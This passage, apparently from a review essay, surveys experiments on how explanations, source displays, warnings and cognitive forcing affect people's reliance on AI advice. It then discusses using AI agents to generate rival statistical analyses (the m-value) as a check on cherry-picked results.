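| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
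| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with the passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%). Those who read the explanation mostly followed GPT-3.5, while those who read the passages caught more of its errors but also disagreed with more of its correct verdicts. People spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. With both, they spent 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than with either one alone.

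Showing readers arguments for and against an AI's verdict should help because they can compare the arguments and notice which is weaker. Compared with a single explanation, this reduced agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 percentage points, but it also reduced agreement with right ones by 14. At those rates, it leads to more accurate decisions only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. Palod and colleagues found the same pattern with their two-sided explanations, with effects about half as large.

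The drawback arises because a language model can also argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. He ranked fifth, but GPT-3.5's supporting argument repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. At other times, GPT-3.5's arguments for and against a claim reached the same conclusion, which gave people a clue about which side was wrong. People mentioned this in about 27% of their comments on the arguments. Current models are probably better at defending whichever side they are assigned, which would remove this clue.

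### Evidence in the same window

People might use sources more if they didn't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two short documents in boxes beside each AI verdict, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both for every claim. The study is also the final chapter of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

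Participants saw eight claims, each with a verdict from a mid-sized language model and a percentage showing how certain the model was. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The third group got only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

The uncertainty explanations came from CLUE, a method Sun and colleagues describe in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). They argue that people can't do much with a percentage alone because it doesn't show where the doubt comes from. CLUE finds phrases in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict, then has the model describe how each pair affects its certainty. A reader could then look up the conflicting phrases and decide for herself.

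| What people saw with the verdict and evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

None of these differences was significant. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the certainty figure alone, but they made no better use of the verdicts. Some found the uncertainty explanations confusing, perhaps because a single explanation could list reasons for both more and less certainty.

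Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence in front of them. That may be true, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Use of wrong verdicts was 4 points higher with a verdict explanation than with the certainty figure alone. Kim and colleagues found a rise of about that size when they added an explanation to a bare answer, and Warren's groups were too small to reliably detect a difference that small. Rejecting a verdict was also easier in Warren's experiment, since people could ask for more research instead of committing to the opposite answer.

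Some people seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the documents. Among people who saw only the certainty figure, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

The percentage itself had a clearer effect. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below. Warren and colleagues had chosen claims for which high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones, so the percentage could not help anyone find the errors. The study used only eight claims, so differences between them may explain some of the 16-point gap. Still, people evidently respond to a stated certainty even when it is uninformative, so a developer who displays one needs to make sure it tracks accuracy.

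### Warnings, highlighted words and missing answers

Many chatbots display a warning to check important information. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a warning with two more elaborate displays. Its 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jelly beans in another. They gave a first answer, read advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and then answered again.

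One group read the plain advice. A second group also read a sentence asking them to verify the information, since the AI might not know their full situation. A third group saw the less certain words highlighted, in deep red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group read advice that gave the reasoning without the answer, so they had to work it out.

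The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards GPT-4o's number.

| Display | Good LSAT advice followed | Bad LSAT advice followed | Good jar advice followed | Bad jar advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
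| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, the warning raised discernment from 10 to 27 points, and it was the only display that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the warning was identical under good and bad advice. It could have helped only by making people read more carefully, yet they spent hardly any more time on the advice than people without a warning. The result also depends on two questions and is one of 12 such comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. On the jar task, the warning slightly lowered acceptance of both good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning they see under every answer.

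The highlighting made people more sceptical of LSAT advice in general. They took longer over the highlighted advice than the plain version, and rated it less accurate and less helpful. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the highlighted words. One reason for the scepticism may be that the highlighting marks uncertainty about wording, which can have little to do with whether the advice is right. A model choosing between "so" and "therefore" gives each a fairly low probability, even if it would reach the same conclusion with either.

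Leaving the answer out of the advice was meant to make people think. In the jar task, it made them follow good and bad advice equally often, so discernment fell from 19 points to zero. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got the plain version. Some probably saw no point in finishing GPT-4o's arithmetic when they already had their own estimate.

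### A paradox and its revision

A model can also display the probability it assigns to each possible answer. If the top two are close, the reader has reason to reconsider. In *The Persuasion Paradox* (April 2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues reported that showing these probabilities worked much better than explaining the answer. They found that fluent explanations made people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate.

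In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding a written explanation or a heatmap of the important image regions did not improve accuracy further (it was 48.8%), but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

In the second, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four. On those four, students who saw a written explanation answered correctly 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probabilities. The first version of the paper reported that such rates differed significantly between displays (p < 0.001).

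A revision in August dropped the phrase "Persuasion Paradox" and changed the title to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The two percentages stayed the same, but the differences among the four groups with AI help were no longer significant (p = 0.055). The first version gave the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, so it seems to have reported the accuracy result twice. That test also included the students without AI, who solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so the groups would differ significantly even if the displays had no effect.

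A gap of 21 points can fall short of significance because each group had only 20 people. Each student saw four AI errors, making 80 judgments per group. Students shown an explanation corrected 13 of the errors, and those shown probabilities corrected 30. That gap would be convincing if 80 different people had made the judgments, but a student who always defers to the AI fails four times, so a few such students can produce much of the difference. The revised result doesn't show that the displays work equally well, so a real advantage for probabilities is still quite possible, and a larger study could test it.

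The third experiment, with 80 students and ten LSAT questions, pointed the other way.

| What people saw with the LSAT answer | Right answers accepted | AI's errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The revision gives this result equal weight and recommends matching the display to the task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal argument better than it suits a visual pattern. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

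Even the advice to use explanations for verbal reasoning may be premature. Bansal and colleagues tested about 100 people per condition and found that explanations on LSAT questions made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Their result may differ from Cohen's because their explanations were shorter and partly hand-written, because of the particular questions used, or because Cohen had only 20 students in each group.

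The revision matters for the other display studies because many are just as fragile. Si and colleagues had 16 people per group, Bo and colleagues used two LSAT questions, and Kim's finding about contradictions depends on three explanations. In studies this small, a few unusual people or questions can produce large percentage differences. A general claim about explanations needs to hold across several tasks, and the "paradox" did not hold across both tasks tested in its own paper.

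### Better judgment or general scepticism

The table shows by how many percentage points each display changed acceptance. For Cohen's experiments, it shows the change in errors corrected instead, because a student could reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one.

| Change in the display | Study | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
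| Links added to a bare answer | Kim and colleagues | −10 | +6 | about 20 seconds |
| Links added to an explanation | Kim and colleagues | −6 | +2 | about 20 seconds |
| Contradictory instead of consistent explanation | Kim and colleagues | −14 | not tested | no significant change |
| Passages instead of an explanation | Si and colleagues | −19 | −8 | 1.5 minutes |
| Passages added to an explanation | Si and colleagues | −8 | 0 | 1.7 minutes |
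| Arguments for and against instead of one explanation | Si and colleagues | −21 | −14 | a second argument to read |
| Explanation of uncertainty added to a percentage | Warren and colleagues | −3 | −1 | two or three paragraphs to read |
| Warning, LSAT | Bo and colleagues | −12 | +5 | very little |
| Warning, jars | Bo and colleagues | −8 | −6 | very little |
| Highlighted words, LSAT | Bo and colleagues | −18 | −14 | moderate |
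| Highlighted words, jars | Bo and colleagues | −3 | 0 | moderate |
| Answer left out, LSAT | Bo and colleagues | −19 | −8 | large |
| Answer left out, jars | Bo and colleagues | −16 | −35 | nearly double |
| Probabilities instead of an explanation, puzzles | Cohen and colleagues | 21 more errors corrected per 100 | −8 | a figure per option to read |
| Probabilities instead of an explanation, LSAT | Cohen and colleagues | 12.5 fewer errors corrected per 100 | −34 | a figure per option to read |

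Links to good sources have the strongest evidence of improving discernment. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, all 308 participants saw every version of the display, and links reduced acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones. Adding passages to an explanation had a similar effect, but the effect on wrong answers was not statistically significant. The main weakness of links is that few people open them, so some researchers have built tools and prompts that make people verify an answer.

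Showing people opposing arguments, or passages without an explanation, also improved discernment in Si's figures, but it led them to reject more right answers. Highlighting words on the LSAT questions mainly made people more sceptical of all answers, right or wrong, and leaving out the answer to the jar questions made their judgment worse. The warning helped on one task but mostly produced general scepticism on the other.

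As AI systems improve, scepticism leads people to reject more right answers for each wrong one they avoid. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and people respond to opposing arguments as they did in Si's experiment. For every 100 answers, replacing a single explanation with arguments for and against would stop people accepting about one wrong answer and make them reject about 13 right ones. That might be worthwhile when a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as before an operation, but hardly when little is at stake, such as in a question about baseball.

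## Getting people to check, and comparing a story with its rivals

People can ignore anything a developer puts beside an answer, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a link. A stronger measure changes what people must do before they can accept the answer.

### Answering before the AI does

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think before deciding. Doctors already used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) then tested the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

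In some versions, the suggestion appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, participants either answered before seeing it and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| What people got | Copied the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | Chose correctly overall |
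|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing version | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing made people copy fewer of the AI's wrong choices, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the measure also included the choice of replacement ingredient, the fall in overreliance (from 30% to 26%) was not significant.

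Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing probably made people miss some answers they would otherwise have gotten right. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because the 5-point drop could be due to chance.

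People found the forcing versions more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but did not rate them significantly lower on trust or on wanting to use them. These averages support a milder version of Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people like least the designs that help them most. However, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a developer who picks designs by popularity may well pick the wrong ones. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. On the full task, it raised their accuracy when the suggestions were wrong from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% among the rest.

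Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, that tested giving only part of an explanation so that people had to work out the rest. On route-finding and proofreading tasks, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. A good explanation makes answers to both tasks easy to check, so the result fits the view that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier.

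The most discouraging result concerns having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants answered first.

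Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. When the AI was always wrong, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance (95% interval: about −2 to +27 points), but there was no sign of a benefit. The answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not get worse as the AI deteriorated, so the later errors came from people abandoning good answers. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, and only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. Having an opinion already does not protect people who think the other party knows better. Barron and Fries had a similar result when they asked investors to interpret a company's record before hearing from an advisor.

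A forcing step may work better if it directs people to a particular weakness. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced both a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both was no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preferences again failed to predict what worked best.

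Developers could also reserve forcing for people who seem to need it. In the logs that Liu and colleagues collected, people who overrelied heavily on the chatbot skipped the instructions, pasted whole sections and kept returning to it, while people who caught its errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Software could detect the first pattern and interrupt only then, which would annoy fewer people. Liu and colleagues propose this but have not tested it.

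### Buttons that check a claim

Making people think does little good if they lack the knowledge to find the error, so a verification tool looks for evidence for them. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a health chatbot, which then gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Some saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, others had to click the button before going on, and the rest had neither.

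According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the participants checked when checking was optional. Those people may have been suspicious already, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking itself lowers trust. A limitation that matters more for developers is that the chatbot's information was always false. Any loss of trust therefore counted as an improvement, and the experiment cannot show whether a button would also make people doubt true answers.

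It is also unclear how often people check what a company's chatbot tells them when they are using it to get something done. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on this question and found few studies of such chatbots in real use. They distinguish between whether a person suspects an error, whether she checks, and whether the answer affects her decision. She may suspect an error and not check, or check and miss it. All 18 studies in their table examined the effect on decisions, but only six examined checking and only two examined suspicion. So when a remedy fails, researchers often can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked badly.

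### Warnings and lessons in logic

A general warning is the easiest remedy to apply, but Blanchard and colleagues judge the evidence for it weak and mixed. In one trial they review, by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, Spearing and colleagues discredited AI as a source before people read AI-written misinformation. This lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the misinformation's influence, so people can evidently consider chatbots unreliable without doubting a particular text.

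Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and have had plenty of warning, yet a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI fabrications by May 2026. A company may undo its own warning by advertising the chatbot as reliable. A warning also doesn't necessarily protect the company. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading statement even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

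More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people who received descriptions of where an AI tended to fail noticed more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three domains. With such a warning, people know where checking is most likely to help, but somebody has to know the AI's weak points first, and these change with each new model.

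The case for lessons in logic rests more on argument than on evidence. Danry and colleagues recommended them without testing them, and their own examples show that a lie can logically support a false verdict. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which steps taken at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Practice with an AI tutor may do harm. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing them with an AI. They did 21% better during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. That study tested practice with a helper, though, and a course that taught people to find errors by themselves might do better.

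### How a result compares with its rivals

These measures all help people examine one answer, but they are much less useful against a story fitted to data, because people can check the story thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Most of the opposing analyses that agents wrote for Miao and colleagues passed expert review. People can detect such a story by seeing where it falls among the other analyses that somebody could have reported.

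Miao and colleagues measure this position with the m-value, short for "multiverse value". A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often different data would give a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value holds the data fixed and asks how often a different defensible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If t is the reported result, then

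m = 2 × the smaller of these two shares: analyses with a result of t or less, and analyses with a result of t or more.

The doubling allows for results that are extreme in the other direction, as it does in an ordinary two-sided p-value.

In an invented example, a company reports that people who use its app sleep 30 minutes longer. AI agents analyse the same data in 200 ways that pass review, and only four of these (2%) give 30 minutes or more, so m is twice that share, or 0.04. This means that a reader who asked for another reasonable analysis would almost certainly get less than 30 minutes. If the company had reported nine minutes, and 90 of the 200 analyses had given nine or more, m would have been 0.90. Neither value of m measures how much longer people really sleep.

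If an honest analyst picks her method at random from the same pool, every m-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so 5% of honest results have an m-value below 0.05. A low value is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of cherry-picking. A high value doesn't rule out cherry-picking, because an analyst who draws ten analyses at random and reports the largest result will get an m-value below 0.05 only about 22% of the time. With 100 draws, the figure is 92%. The measure therefore works well for catching someone who let an agent search for an hour, but poorly for catching someone who tried a few analyses and kept the best.

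### How agents supply the rivals

Researchers have long wanted to map the alternatives to a published analysis, but they had to list them by hand and were limited to those they could think of. Agents can generate the list. Miao and colleagues call their procedure Agentic Bootstrap, and for the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state it went as follows:

1. A language model wrote descriptions of researchers who favoured immigration, opposed it or had no stated view.
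2. Twenty agents worked from each description and fitted 100 statistical models each, as in the experiment with assigned beliefs.
3. The software recorded every model, including those an agent would never have chosen to report. This produced about 6,000 analyses.
4. Other agents reviewed them, which left 4,392.
5. The researchers compared each published result with these 4,392 and calculated its m-value.

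The whole reference set cost about $100, and it serves for every claim anyone makes about that question and dataset.

They applied it to 897 analyses by 42 human research teams. Of these, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5%, and 1.8% were in the most extreme 1%. If the teams had chosen at random from the same pool, those shares would have been 5% and 1%. Among the teams' statistically significant results, 40% were in the most extreme 5%. Significant results are more likely to be extreme anyway, but only 16.7% of the agents' significant results were that extreme, so the human rate was 2.4 times as high.

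Selective reporting would explain this pattern, but other causes are possible. About 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and these analyses could look extreme just because the methods differed. Each team also contributed about 21 analyses on average, and a team's analyses tend to resemble one another, so a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

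The pool may be the more important finding. The middle 95% of the agents' results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it, and a result more than about two standard errors from zero is statistically significant. A researcher could therefore report a significant effect in either direction and still have an unremarkable m-value. On this question, the spread between analyses was 2.8 times as wide as the margin of error in a typical single analysis.

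### Who does the sampling

An m-value depends on which agents produced the rival analyses. The sleep-app company could build its own reference set from agents told that the app works. If 20 of their 200 analyses gave 30 minutes or more, the m-value would rise from 0.04 to 0.20, and the claim would look ordinary. Miao and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing agents with opposing views, but no rule determines the right mixture.

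They also rebuilt the reference set with GPT-5.4, a different company's model. The two sets agreed on whether an analysis was in the most extreme 5% for 93% of the human analyses, compared with about 77% expected by chance. But most analyses are not extreme, so agreement on those is easy. If both sets flagged the same number of analyses, each would miss about a quarter of those the other flagged. This is reliable enough for describing a field of research but not for accusing a particular researcher.

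Two models can also overlook the same things. In Gao and Xiao's study, none of the 150 agents used a method that most human teams had chosen. If nearly all agents make the same mistake and the reviewing agents miss it, the correct analysis will have the low m-value. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the agents, their assigned views and their prompts, and recommend publishing all of these with it. As companies replace their models, it may become impossible to repeat the calculation exactly.

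### Plans, prompts and counts

An older remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before they see the data. This prevents them from choosing a method by its result if the plan is detailed enough. Deciding in advance what to measure is not enough. When Miao and colleagues made all agents estimate the effect of the same measure of immigration on the same measure of support for welfare, agents with opposing beliefs still reported different results. Bertran and colleagues also fixed the quantity to be estimated, but in their data on television news the estimates still ranged from negative to positive. A useful plan would also have to specify the control variables, how to treat outliers and how to calculate standard errors.

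Bertran and colleagues suggest using agents to find the gaps in a plan. They gave agents the published method of one human team that had studied referees' red cards, and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the choices the team had not documented made little difference. If the estimates had scattered, the researchers could have traced which missing detail was responsible.

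Preregistration is easy to fake when the data already exist. An AI agent could fit 100 models for under two dollars, and its owner could then register the best one as if he had planned it all along. Preregistration also suits research better than conversation, since a chatbot user who pastes in last quarter's sales figures has no plan to register.

Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish the exact prompts they gave an AI, along with their code and data. That would expose any prompt that asked for a particular result. But a researcher can also run a neutral prompt 50 times and report only the result they prefer, so readers need to know the number of attempts too.

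An investor can use that number to decide how good a fit to demand. If a false story is fixed before the data arrive, the chance that it fits at least five times as well as the truth is at most one in five. If the founder can choose among four such stories, that limit rises to four in five. An investor who knows that he tried four should therefore demand a fit four times as good before she is equally impressed.

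The number of stories tried is misleading, however, when the narrator has read the data first. A language model that has seen the founder's record can write a well-fitting story on its first attempt, so reporting that it tried only one would be accurate but uninformative. Agents that fit models one after another leave a log of their search, but a model that writes a story in one go does not.

### New data

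The remaining option is to test the story on data that the narrator had not seen. Suppose the founder's sixth startup fails. The probability of this was 20% under his story, that only the last three startups counted, and 43% under the true story. The new result therefore favours the true story by about two to one. But if the investor adds it to the old record, the false story still fits the full record better (1/60 against 1/140). She has to judge the stories on the new result alone, because the founder shaped his to match the old results.

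One new startup is weak evidence, and a person who must decide today may have no new data at all. Someone with a large dataset can still test the AI's story on data it hasn't seen, by giving it half the dataset and keeping the other half for the test. This works properly only once, because if she reports the outcome and asks for a better story, the AI will fit the next one to the second half too.

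New data can expose a story built on coincidence, but they can't settle a disagreement about what to measure. If one analyst counts newly arrived immigrants and another counts all foreign-born residents, they may reach opposing answers from this year's survey and the same opposing answers from next year's. Readers need to see such rival analyses side by side, which the m-value's reference set allows.

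### The theory's assumptions

The measures remove different assumptions of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory.

| Measure | Assumption it removes |
|---|---|
| Answering before the AI | Receivers have no story of their own |
| Warnings about AI as a source | Receivers don't discount biased sources |
| Rival analyses and the m-value | Receivers have no other stories to compare, and ignore how the narrator chose his |
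| Publishing prompts and the number of attempts | Receivers ignore how the narrator chose his story |
| Preregistration and new data | The narrator can fit his story to the data that test it |

The table leaves out verification buttons because the theory's narrators never misstate the facts, and lessons in logic because its receivers already reason flawlessly from whatever story they accept. No measure in the table removes the assumption that receivers judge a story only by how well it fits the facts. To reject a story that fits well but is far-fetched, a person has to know enough about the subject, such as startups, sleep or immigration, to see that it is far-fetched.
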